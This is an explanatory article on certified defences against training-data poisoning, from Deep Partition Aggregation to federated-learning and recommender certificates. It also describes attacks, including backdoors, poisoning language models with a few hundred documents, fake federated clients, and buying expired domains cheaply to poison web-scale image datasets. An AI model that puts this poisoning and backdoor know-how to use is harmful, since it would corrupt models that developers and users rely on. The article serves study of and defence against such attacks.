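# Counting Poisoned Training Data by Example, Website, Contributor or Near-Duplicate Cluster

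## What a poisoning certificate promises and what it counts

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker who can insert, alter or remove training items can change how the trained model behaves without modifying the model directly. Each item the attacker inserts, alters or removes for this purpose is a poisoned example. The attacker may want the model to fail across the board, to make a single error such as mislabeling one chosen photograph, or to have a backdoor, which makes it give a wrong answer whenever an input contains a hidden trigger.

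Such attacks are possible because of how developers gather data. Training sets have grown from thousands of items to millions or billions, and Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, argue that at this size nobody can ensure that every item is reliable. The attacker also doesn't need a large share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to compromise language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which is a good reason to want guarantees in absolute numbers as well as percentages.

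Many defences try to find and delete the poisoned examples, or to train in a way that blunts their effect. A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against tomorrow's, which is why Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, describe the field as something of a cat-and-mouse game. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every attack within a stated budget. The budget is the largest attack the certificate covers, stated as a number of units. The unit of counting may be a training example, a web domain, a contributor, a cluster of near-identical items or a day. The proof assumes nothing about what the poisoned examples contain or how cleverly the attacker designed them, only that the attack stays within the budget.

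Defining how many changes are "too many" requires a measure of how far a poisoned training set lies from the clean one. The usual measure is the symmetric difference, which is the number of items that appear in only one of the two sets. If the clean set holds A, B and C, and the poisoned set holds A, B, D and E, the difference is three, because C is missing and D and E are new. Inserting or deleting an example adds one to the difference. Replacing an example, retouching an image or changing its label adds two, because each counts as a deletion and an insertion. A certificate that allows a difference of 30 therefore covers 30 new images but only 15 altered ones. Some certificates, described below, count changes differently.

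A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the proof only rules out that an attack within the budget changed it. The developer never sees the clean training set, only the one that arrived, including any poison. The certificate still covers the clean set because the number of insertions and removals separating two sets is the same in both directions. If the set in hand gives a certificate of 30 and the attacker made at most 30 insertions and removals, the clean set would have given the same prediction.

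### Deep Partition Aggregation, step by step

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) is the easiest certificate to analyse. Levine and Feizi (2020) presented it as, to their knowledge, the first certified defence against general poisoning, meaning any mixture of insertions and deletions.

DPA first divides the training set into k disjoint parts, called partitions. It applies a hash function (a fixed rule that turns an item into a whole number) to each example, divides the result by k, and uses the remainder to choose the partition. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. Almost any rule works, provided that the result depends only on the example's own value. Inserting a new image then changes only the partition it is assigned to. If the developer had instead cut the file into consecutive blocks of 200 images, inserting one at the top would have pushed the last image of each block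 into the next, changing every partition.

The developer then trains k models, each on only one partition. Training must be exactly repeatable because the proof assumes that an untouched partition always yields the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each partition before training and set the random seed to the partition's number. At test time, each of the k models casts one vote for the input's class. The class with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them, and a tie goes to the class with the smaller index number.

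Here is why one inserted example can change only one vote. The example enters a single partition. The other k − 1 partitions hold exactly what they held before, so training on them produces exactly the same models, which return exactly the same outputs. The affected model may go completely haywire, but it still has one vote. The worst outcome for the defender is that this vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, so that the winner loses one and the runner-up gains one. The vote gap (votes for the winner minus votes for the runner-up) shrinks by two. Deleting an example works the same way. So the certified number is half the gap, rounded down, with a small correction for ties:

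ρ(x) = ⌊ ( n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n_c′ + 1[c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ⌋

In this formula, n_c is the number of models that output the winning class c for the input x, and n_c′ is the same count for a rival class c′. The term 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if the rival has the smaller index and 0 otherwise. A rival with the smaller index wins ties and so needs one fewer vote to win, which is why the term adds one to its count.

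Take 250 models, of which 150 output "cat", 90 output "dog" and the other ten scatter their votes. The gap is 60 and the certificate is 30. After 30 insertions the worst possible count is 120 to 120, which "cat" survives if it has the smaller index. If "dog" has the smaller index, the tie already means defeat, and the certificate drops to 29. With 31 insertions the count could be 119 to 121, and the proof has nothing more to offer. (The rest of this section assumes that "cat" wins ties.)

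Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The median certificate in the table is the budget at which half of the test images are still classified correctly and certified.

| Training set | Partitions | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote, no attack | Accuracy of a single model |
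|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| GTSRB, 39,209 images | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

Results published in 2020 certified at least half of the test images against over 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. These are about 0.85% and less than 0.02% of the training sets. The gap arises because MNIST can be split into more partitions before accuracy falls too far. Even a unanimous vote of k models gives a certificate of only k/2, so a large certificate requires many models, and more models means less data for each. Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that 20 examples per model are enough. With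 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, each model trains on about 50 photographs and classifies fewer than a quarter of images correctly. Voting improves accuracy, but fewer than half of the test images get the right label even without an attack, so there is no median certificate.

The certificate also holds for each test image separately, and the 509 insertions that might overturn one image's prediction need not be the same 509 that overturn another's. Spoiling many predictions with one batch of poison is therefore harder than the table suggests.

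The unit of counting changes even within this one paper. Levine and Feizi built a second version for attackers who can change labels but not images. Because the images can be trusted, every model can learn visual features from the whole unlabelled collection, and the partitions only restrict which labels each model sees. This version certified the median MNIST image against 645 label flips and the median CIFAR-10 image against 392. The 645 is not directly comparable with the general certificate's 509, because the general certificate counts a label flip as two changes, a removal and an insertion, while the second version counts it as one. Two is an overcount, since the pixel-sum hash ignores labels, so the old and new versions of a relabelled image fall in the same partition and can affect only one vote. In the most extreme case, telling ones from sevens, Levine and Feizi could certify against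 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, or 45.8% of them. That number is impressive mainly because the attacker cannot change the images.

### Where certificates stand now

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) call partition-and-vote schemes the current state of the art among certifiable defences against general poisoning. Most of the progress since 2020 has come from getting stronger guarantees from the same voting method.

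Wang, Levine and Feizi, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the models' training sets overlap in a controlled way. They hash the examples into k × d small buckets, then use a second fixed rule to send each bucket to d of the k × d models. If k and d are both three, there are nine buckets and nine models, and each model trains on three buckets. One poisoned example reaches d of the k × d models, the same share as in DPA. But the example's bucket determines which d models it reaches, and some of them may already vote for the runner-up, so changing them wouldn't help the attacker. Taking this into account allows a larger certificate.

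Rezaei and colleagues changed the election. In plain DPA, a model that votes for neither of the top two classes contributes nothing to the gap. Their Run-Off Election holds a second round in which every model must choose between the two leading classes, according to which of them it scores higher. They illustrate this with seven models where one poisoned example could overturn the ordinary vote, while the run-off takes at least two. The attacker also gains some new options, for instance pushing the eventual winner out in the first round, so the proof has to take the smaller of two certificates, one for each round. On top of Finite Aggregation the second round raised certified accuracy by up to 4.79% on MNIST, 4.73% on CIFAR-10 and 3.54% on GTSRB. (A warning for anyone comparing papers: Rezaei and colleagues define a certificate as a lower bound on the number of examples that an attacker needs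 for success. Levine and Feizi report the number that the prediction survives. A 31 in the first convention is a 30 in the second.)

There may be little room to improve these certificates with the same training set and learner. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that a learner needs about n examples to learn the task, and if one in every n is poisoned, a sample of that size will contain one poisoned example on average. With 50,000 images and a task that takes 1,000 to learn, the limit would be about 50. The paper proves the conjecture for a few simplified classification problems, but the general case is unproven. If it is true,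 DPA is already close to the best possible design, because it splits N examples into about N/n groups of n and lets each group vote. Better certificates would then have to come from learners that need less data. In the paper's experiments, changing only the data augmentation (the artificial variations of each training image) doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, without reducing accuracy.

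The ceiling is more restrictive on larger datasets. Wang and Feizi ran DPA on a shrunken version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, using between three and 16 partitions. Even with 16 partitions, no prediction can have a certificate above eight insertions, which is half the number of partitions. The number of partitions is limited because a thousand-class problem needs a lot of data per model, which leaves few models to vote. Training time was not the limit, since making each model narrower let them train all 16 in 2.9 hours on one graphics card, against 5.3 hours for a single large model. Running the 16 models took longer, at about 78 seconds for the 50,000 validation images against about 14 for the single model.

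Mohgaonkar and colleagues address a different weakness, the assumption that one poisoned example is enough to change one model's output. That assumption is safe when nothing is known about the models, but very pessimistic when a partition holds thousands of examples. For each model, their method calculates the smallest number of label flips in its partition that would switch its output to each other class. It then finds the fewest flips overall that would change the ensemble's result. Suppose ten models agree unanimously, and each would need 50 flips to switch. The ordinary formula gives a certificate of five. But the attacker has to switch six models, which takes 300 flips, so the true certificate is 299. On CIFAR-10, their ensemble of ten partitions withstood up to 26.5% more label flips in the median than the older certificate gives with 1,000 partitions. The method covers only label flips,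 and the exact calculation applies to very wide networks that behave like kernel methods, a simpler and better-understood class of models.

Some certificates don't use a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes bounds on the parameters that an ordinary training run could produce if an attacker had poisoned a limited number of examples. The bounds are valid but can be too loose to be useful. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by writing the attack, the whole training run and the final test as a single optimisation problem and solving it exactly. So far this has been possible only for small, linear models. In this paper's threat model, the attacker replaces up to n examples, each replacement takes its original's place in the training order, and each counts as one. A budget of 30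 here is therefore a budget of 60 in Levine and Feizi's threat model. Because the training set keeps its size, the threat model does not quite fit an attacker who only inserts new items, which is the easiest attack for an outsider to make on a web-scale dataset.

The approach can also fail when there is too little data to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) considers attackers who may poison both labels and links in a graph network, which classifies items partly by the links between them. Labels and links are so sparse that about ten partitions is the practical limit, and hardly any usable certificate remains against even one poisoned label or link.

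Generated text adds another difficulty, because a language model produces a long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each chosen from a huge vocabulary. Targeted Partition Aggregation, an algorithm from February 2026, applies the partition vote to this setting and gives two guarantees. The stricter one, stability, means that no attack within the budget changes the output. The looser one, validity, means that no such attack produces a particular harmful output. Validity often holds against a much larger budget. In the earlier vote of 150 to 90, an attacker needs to turn 31 models to change the result. If the harmful output starts with no votes, the attacker needs to turn 80 or 81 models to make it win, depending on ties, because it must overtake both "cat" and "dog".

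In the largest experiment, the defenders fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model to call the right software tool on request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100 each. The median certificate was 249 poisoned examples, which is practically the maximum for 500 voters and about 0.5% of the training set. The ensemble picked the correct tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model without fine-tuning. A response took 150 seconds on a single graphics card instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would reduce this. Training on preference data (pairs of answers, one of them marked as better) was harder to certify. With 20 partitions and a budget of nine poisoned examples, an ordinary vote guaranteed an unchanged first token for 10–46% of prompts, depending on the model, and the run-off vote raised this to 42–62%. Although certifying text is new,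 the budget is still a number of training examples, as it was in 2020.

### From examples to sources

An attacker more often controls a source that supplies a group of training examples, such as a web domain, a user account or a company that sells labelled data, and rarely gets hold of individual examples at random. Because the certificate counts individual examples, finding out how well it protects against an attacker who controls a source requires working out how many examples that source supplies.

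The earlier vote of 150 to 90 has a certificate of 30 insertions. For sources that add new material, the certificate covers three hostile sources of ten examples each, 30 sources of one example each, or a single source of up to 30 examples. An attacker who takes over an existing source and replaces its contents uses up two units of the certificate for each example, so the same certificate covers only one hijacked source of ten examples. The largest hijacked source it covers has 15 examples.

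Outside the budget the certificate gives no information, which is different from saying that the attack works. So it is worth asking what a source of 100 examples could really do to this ensemble. If the hash scatters its examples at random over the 250 partitions, some will land together. The expected number of partitions with at least one of them is

250 × (1 − (249/250)^100) ≈ 83.

A source that can choose its hash values will avoid such collisions and affect 100 partitions. This is plausible because the rule is fixed and a sum of pixel values is easy to adjust. Whether or not it does this, the source affects far more than the 30 models the certificate allows for.

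Collisions make little difference for smaller sources. Thirty examples scattered at random touch about 28 partitions, so collisions reduce the number of votes they can change by about two. Random scattering also wastes examples on partitions whose models already output "dog", as 90 of the 250 do. If every touched model turns to "dog", a source with no control over its hash values needs roughly 54 examples on average to close the gap, against 31 for a source that places each example in a partition whose model outputs "cat". The certificate therefore underestimates how many examples an attacker without that control needs, but by a factor of less than two. This is small compared with the factor of a hundred or a thousand by which a source can exceed the budget.

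How the examples are spread over sources matters much more. Two training sets of 50,000 images could both have a certificate of 30 images. If one came from 5,000 contributors who supplied ten images each, its certificate would cover three malicious contributors. If the other came from 500 contributors who supplied 100 each, its certificate would not cover even one, although the proof is the same. The published medians convert in the same way. The 509 insertions on MNIST would cover 50 sources of ten examples or five of 100. The 249 examples in the tool-calling experiment would cover 24 sources of ten or two of 100, and one contributor with 1% of the data would have supplied more than twice that many. The nine insertions on CIFAR-10 would not cover a single source of ten.

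An attacker who controls very little of the data can still exceed every budget counted in examples. When several parties each supply one column of a table, such as the readings of one sensor, one party can alter every example in the training set by tampering with its own column.

The proofs are still valid, and they count examples because a training set is a set of examples, each assigned to a partition separately. A designer can choose other units. Hashing a user's ID instead of the content puts everything from that user in one partition, where 100 examples can change only one vote. Exact copies already share a partition under the ordinary rule, though near-copies may not. Wang and Feizi also point to Temporal Aggregation, which trains each model on data from a different period and certifies against attacks that start too late or last too briefly to change the prediction. Each of these alternatives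 has its own weak point. A budget in users, for example, is only as good as the developer's ability to tell whether 40 accounts belong to 40 people.

The mismatch predates DPA. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) open by observing that "an attacker can inject malicious data simply by creating a user account". They also let the attacker add data but not modify existing data, reasoning that modification would first require breaking into the system. Both remarks concern what an attacker can access in practice, but they define the attacker's budget as a fraction ε of the clean data, so with n clean examples the attacker may add εn poisoned ones.

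Their certificate also differs from DPA's. Their defender removes outliers and trains on the rest, and the certificate gives an approximate upper bound on the model's overall loss, so it does not guarantee any particular prediction. It assumes that the training data are representative of the test data and that removing outliers does little damage to the clean examples. The results varied widely between datasets. For images of ones and sevens, with a defender who knew the true centre of each class, they could certify a test error of at most 7% after an attacker added 30% poisoned data. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the same 30% raised the error to 40%. On a collection of film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

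For a review site with 10,000 honest reviews, that 3% is 300 fake ones. The bound is the same whether they come from 300 accounts that post once each or from one account that posts 300 times. But these attacks take very different work to carry out, and the site could stop the single account by limiting posts per account, yet might never notice the 300 separate ones. Other attackers might buy a lapsed web domain that thousands of image links still point to, or spend a few minutes editing a website just before someone takes a snapshot of it. A developer can have a sound guarantee counted in examples and still have no idea how much money or effort any of these attackers would need to get past it. So for each defence and each attack, we need to find out which unit tracks what an attacker has the resources to do.

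## Federated learning: a certificate that counts contributors

In federated learning, many devices or organisations (the clients) train one shared model while their data stay where they are. In each round, a central server sends the clients the current model, they train it on their own data, and the server combines the changes they send back, usually by averaging them. Google trains next-word prediction for its Android keyboard this way, with phones as the clients.

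Each client is a source, because it supplies a group of training examples, which the server never sees. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides a certificate for this setting whose budget is a number of malicious clients. These may be genuine devices that an attacker has taken over or fake ones that the attacker has created. The certificate counts clients because earlier certificates hold only up to a fixed number of poisoned examples, and a single malicious client can poison any number of its own. A client can also skip the training and send the server arbitrary numbers, which leaves no poisoned examples to count. If the server uses plain averaging, one such client can set the shared model's parameters to any values.

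### One client, one vote

FLCert has two variants. The simpler one, FLCert-D (for "deterministic"), applies DPA's partition vote to clients. The server hashes each client's user ID to a number between 1 and N, and the clients with the same number form a group. Each group trains its own model by ordinary federated learning, and the N models vote. Each client belongs to only one group, so a malicious client can change at most one vote, however many examples it poisons and whatever it sends to the server. As in DPA, the certified number is half the vote gap, rounded down, with the same correction for ties, but it counts malicious clients instead of poisoned examples. The earlier vote of 150 to 90 would therefore be certified against 30 malicious clients.

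FLCert-D changes how examples are assigned to groups by using a source-keyed partition, which depends on the source's identity and not on the content. Cao and colleagues chose user IDs because a client cannot change its ID after registration, and so cannot move to a second group and corrupt a second model. A hijacked client also keeps its ID and stays in its group, so it counts as one change, whereas a replaced image counts as two in DPA.

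The other variant, FLCert-P (for "probabilistic"), draws each group of k clients at random, so a client may end up in several groups or in none. It comes from an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*. Suppose m of the n clients are malicious. Among all possible groups of k clients, the share with at least one malicious member is 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. In the worst case every one of those groups switches from the winner to the runner-up. The prediction survives as long as

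p_y − p_z > 2 × (1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k))

where p_y and p_z are the shares of all groups that vote for the winner and the runner-up.

The certificate depends heavily on group size. With 1,000 clients in groups of two, 100 malicious clients appear in 19% of the possible groups, so the winner needs a lead of just over 38 percentage points. In groups of ten, they appear in about 65%, and no lead is large enough. Even a unanimous vote covers at most 66 malicious clients with groups of ten, compared with 292 with groups of two. The 292 exceeds the 250 covered by 500 disjoint groups because the proof for disjoint groups has to assume that every malicious client is in a different group, whereas some of the possible pairs must contain two malicious clients.

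Training a model for every possible group is infeasible, since 100 clients form about 17 trillion groups of ten. The server instead trains models for a random sample of groups and estimates the vote shares, so the certificates hold with a stated probability (99.9% for a whole test set in the FLCert experiments). This works with 500 groups but not with 20, the number used for CIFAR-10. With 20 groups, even a unanimous vote is only enough to conclude, at the required confidence, that at least about 45% of all possible groups agree. This is less than a majority, so the random variant could not certify any predictions on that dataset against even one malicious client.

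### What the experiments certified

The FLCert experiments used real users and simulated clients created by dividing a standard dataset. The largest possible certificate in the table is half the number of disjoint groups, rounded down, and it is reached only when the vote is unanimous.

| Data | Clients | Disjoint groups | Largest possible certificate | As a share of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
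| MNIST digits | 1,000 simulated | 500 | 250 clients | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 simulated | 20 | 10 clients | 10% |
| Movement data from smartphones | 30 real users | 15 | 7 clients | 23% |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 real users | 500 | 250 clients | 0.3% |

In the best-known result, on MNIST, Cao and colleagues spread the training images evenly over 1,000 clients, divided the clients into 500 disjoint groups and assumed that 100 clients were malicious. The certified accuracy was 81%, which is the share of test images that the ensemble classified correctly with a certificate of at least 100 clients. For each of these images, the right digit led by at least 200 of the 500 votes. A single model trained by plain averaging was more accurate when all clients were honest, but its certified accuracy fell to zero with one malicious client. In the 2021 paper, Cao and colleagues had reached a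 certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST using 500 random groups of ten clients, but with only 20 malicious clients among 1,000.

Spreading images evenly among clients makes the result look better than it would in practice, because real clients hold different kinds of data. When the researchers gave each client a skewed mix of digits, certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients reached only 74%. A group with two clients who hold mostly fours and nines will probably train a poor model for the other digits. Any partition keyed by source has this problem because it puts each contributor's peculiarities into one model, whereas hashing by content mixes everyone's data. The results varied little over 50 runs with different hash and training seeds, so which clients shared a group mattered much less.

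Training takes little computation for each client, since each works with only one group. On the skewed version of MNIST, 100 rounds per group gave a certified accuracy of 73%, almost the best obtainable. This required no more work from each client than training a single model for 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each round. After training, however, the server must store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction.

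### From clients back to examples

MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each of the 1,000 clients holds 60. If an attacker controls 100 clients and poisons everything they hold, the certificate covers 6,000 poisoned images, or 10% of the training set. It would also cover any number of images those clients added, because they still belong to at most 100 groups. But if the attacker alters one image at each client, the same certificate covers only 100 images, or less than 0.2%.

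Compare this with a certificate counted in examples. To cover the deletion of 6,000 images, DPA would need at least 12,000 models, each trained on about five images. On the other hand, DPA's median certificate of 509 insertions or deletions on MNIST covers an attacker who alters 200 images, each held by a different client. A budget of 100 clients does not. (The two methods train different models and the published figures measure different things, so this compares what the budgets cover and does not rank the defences.)

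Suppose that every source holds s examples, and that one certificate covers attacks on d sources while another covers k altered examples. Altering d examples affects at most d sources, so if k is no larger than d, the source certificate covers every attack that the example certificate does. Altering everything in d sources changes d × s examples, so if k is at least d × s, the example certificate covers every attack that the source certificate does, provided that hostile sources cannot add material. For values of k between these limits, each certificate covers attacks that the other misses. If the source certificate covers 100 clients with 60 images each, this middle range runs from 101 to 5,999 altered images. DPA's 509 changes (254 altered images) fall within it. When sources differ in size, the upper limit becomes the number of examples in the d largest sources.

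So neither unit is better in general. A budget counted in clients suits an attacker who fully controls a few clients, but it poorly suits one who has a small influence on many. If people share a doctored photograph and it ends up on 5,000 phones, it may change the data of all those clients even though the attacker controls none of them. Counted in clients, this attack would far exceed every budget in the table.

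### When one person can be many clients

A client cannot change its user ID after registration, but its owner may be able to register another ID. Sybil identities are accounts, clients or websites that look independent but are run by one actor. FLCert counts each of them separately, so how well its certificate protects against one attacker depends on how many identities that attacker can create.

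*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) argues that an attacker can create a great many fake clients, because a fake client is just a program and one computer can imitate many phones. Taking over genuine phones is difficult or expensive, since the attacker must get past their security software or pay for devices that someone else has already compromised. Earlier work had therefore put the realistic share of compromised clients in a large federation at around 0.01%.

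Cao and Gong tested this with 1,000 genuine clients. The fake clients had only the shared model that the server sent them, and no training data. They returned updates that pulled it towards a model with poor accuracy. When the server used plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on all three datasets. Cao and Gong also tested Trimmed-mean, a defence that discards the most extreme values for each of the model's parameters before averaging. On a dataset of customers' purchases, 100 fake clients reduced accuracy by 32% and 250 reduced it by 49%, even though the defence was given the number of fake clients. Limiting the size of each client's update didn't solve the problem either. On small images of clothing, the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack or a limit.

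None of those defences comes with a guarantee for individual predictions. Cao and Gong mention certificates only briefly, saying that the guarantee in the 2021 paper, which they co-wrote, "does not consider fake clients". This is true of the theorem, which assumes a fixed set of n clients, some of which may turn malicious. The random variant of FLCert makes the same assumption. But the argument for disjoint groups also works for new clients, because each one's ID assigns it to only one group.

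The more serious problem is the number of fake clients. The 81% result covers at most 100 of them among 1,000 genuine clients, and 251 would exceed the largest certificate that 500 groups can give. Recruiting more honest clients doesn't raise that limit unless the server also forms more groups. In the Reddit experiment, 251 fake clients would still be too many, even though they would be a tiny fraction of the 80,000 clients.

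In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) attacked FLCert with fake clients that push the shared model in the same direction every round. When they added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, the error rate rose from 3.34% to 88.06% on MNIST, which is close to guessing, and from 37.92% to 90.00% on CIFAR-10.

This result doesn't refute the certificate. Xie and colleagues ran FLCert with ten groups, so no prediction could have a certificate above five clients, and each group received about 24 fake clients on average. With 500 groups, 240 fake clients assigned by a hash would reach about 191 groups and leave about 309 untouched. Few predictions would have a certificate of 240, which requires a lead of 480 votes, but many could still be right because most of the voting models would be clean. The experiment is good evidence that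 an attacker who can easily create fake clients can overwhelm a small number of groups, but it provides little evidence about a large number.

### Making identities cost something

One response is to require money or effort for each identity. A budget in clients is easy to convert into a price. If an account costs an attacker five dollars, perhaps because it needs a working phone number, then exceeding a budget of 100 clients takes 101 accounts and costs $505. If registration is free and one computer can run hundreds of clients, exceeding the budget costs almost nothing. The proof is the same in both cases, and the system's operator can partly control the price.

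Another defence is to remove clients that behave too much alike. Xie and colleagues tested this against their own attack, in which all fake clients sent the same update. A detector that grouped clients by the similarity of their updates identified the fakes accurately. But it failed once the attacker varied the fake clients' updates enough, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 remained around 90%. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how many people control a set of accounts, at least when those people know that someone is checking.

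Limiting how much each account can contribute does not strengthen FLCert's guarantee, because a client can change at most one vote in FLCert-D whether it holds ten examples or a million. Such limits do help a certificate that counts examples, because they cap how many poisoned examples one account can add.

When a recommender system doesn't limit ratings per account, a single account can contribute far more than an average user. Anyone can open an account on a film or shopping site and rate items. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) certifies recommendations against up to e fake users, each of whom may rate every item and give any scores. In MovieLens-100k, one of the paper's datasets, 943 users gave about 100,000 ratings to 1,682 films, an average of 106 per user. A fake user can rate all 1,682 films, adding ratings equal to 1.7% of the genuine total. A certificate counted in ratings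 would have to tolerate 1,682 fake ratings to cover that one account.

PORE resembles the random variant of FLCert. For MovieLens-100k, it draws 200 users at random, builds a recommender from their ratings, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each recommender picks one film for each user in its sample, and PORE gives each user the ten films picked for them most often. The guarantee can be partial. With at most e fake users, at least r of a user's ten recommendations stay the same. A partial guarantee suits recommendations because a list that loses two of its ten good suggestions is still useful.

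A single fake user would appear in about 21% of the samples, and with three fake users more than half of the samples would contain at least one. But each recommender trained on an affected sample can recommend only one film. To push all ten original films off the list, the attacker must lift ten other films above them, which means dividing the available votes among those ten. PORE's proof accounts for this division. Jia and colleagues also adapted an earlier certificate for classifiers. The adapted version treats each film separately, and on a collection with about ten million ratings it gave no guarantee against even one fake user, whereas PORE still gave guarantees.

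The protection has little effect on accuracy when there is no attack. With a common method that recommends items similar to those a user already likes, 33.3% of PORE's recommendations on MovieLens-100k were films from the user's held-out ratings, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender. On a dataset ten times larger, PORE scored 26.3% and the single recommender 27.0%. But the guarantee weakens as the number of fake users grows, and it may disappear when they approach half of all users.

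PORE also covers only attacks meant to make recommendations worse in general. A seller who pays for fake accounts usually wants to promote one product. An attack that puts that product into everyone's top ten could leave the other nine recommendations unchanged, so even a certificate with r = 9 would not rule it out. Jia and colleagues leave this kind of attack to future work.

They also suggest strengthening the guarantees by assuming that a fake user can rate only a limited number of items. The assumption is reasonable because an account that rates thousands of films is easy to spot. With a limit of 106 ratings, the average for genuine users, an attacker would need 16 accounts to submit as many ratings as one unlimited account. A limit on ratings therefore works best where accounts are hard to get.

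### Identity checks and tracing

The strictest defence is to admit only clients whose identity someone has verified. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is harder when the clients are a few known institutions, such as banks or hospitals. Verification limits the number of identities, but a small set of clients also limits the number of groups. With the 30 users in the movement data, disjoint groups could certify predictions against at most seven malicious clients. Cao and colleagues instead trained 500 random groups of two, which still certified some predictions with eight malicious clients out of 30. This required each client to take part in about 33 groups on average instead of one.

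A small group of verified members can also investigate after an attack. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) is a method for tracing a suspicious error to the data owner who caused it. Several owners train a model together under encryption that hides each owner's data from everyone else. When the finished model makes a suspicious mistake, UTrace checks whether learning from each training example would have pushed the model toward that mistake. It scores each owner by averaging over the few examples that match best, because an average over all examples would hide an owner who had poisoned only one item in a thousand.

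An older approach removes one owner's data, approximates the model that would have resulted, and checks whether the mistake goes away. Rose and colleagues show why this can fail when two owners cooperate. If both hold copies of the same poison, the mistake remains when either owner's data is removed, so the check identifies neither of them. UTrace avoids this problem because its score for an example does not depend on how many copies exist. Rose and colleagues tested UTrace mostly with ten owners, of whom one to four were malicious, using ten attacks on images, text and malware data, and report that it was effective on all three.

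Tracing gives no guarantee in advance, and UTrace assumes that fewer than half of the owners are malicious. The usefulness of tracing also depends on whom it identifies. In a group of ten hospitals, it identifies a hospital, which the others can question or expel. If an app has free registration, tracing identifies only an account, and whoever opened that account can open another.

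## Expired domains in image datasets: many examples, few owners

A domain name works much like an account, except that it can pass to a new owner. Whoever buys a lapsed domain may also gain control of thousands of images that are already part of a training set.

The largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion such entries. The images themselves would take up several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies of other people's images raises copyright and privacy problems. A slide in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* (Carlini, 2023) shows an entry from such a list, which pairs an address on the blogging service Blogspot with the caption "photo of a deer and wildfire". To train a model, a developer has to download each image from its address, often years after someone compiled the list.

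An address in the dataset's list may stop leading to the same picture. Owners lease their domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone else can take over the lease and serve any image they like at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compile the list and the people who later download from it get different views of the same addresses. The attacker cannot edit the captions or add addresses, since the list doesn't change. But the list is public, so the attacker knows which addresses to target, and anyone who downloads from the list while the attacker holds the domain will get the poisoned images.

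Attackers have long bought expired domains to exploit the trust that the previous owners built up, including the domains of defunct banks and domains from which other websites still load code.

### How much of a dataset is for sale

To find out how many images an attacker could take over, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten popular datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two distant data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if at least one registrar (a company that sells domain names) also offered it for sale. They left out domains held by speculators, because these are often slow and expensive to buy. The table gives the results for eight of the datasets.

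| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
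| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, and by then 0.1% of its images were hosted on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

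An attacker spends the least by first buying the domains that host the most images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset, including LAION-400M, for less than $60 a year.

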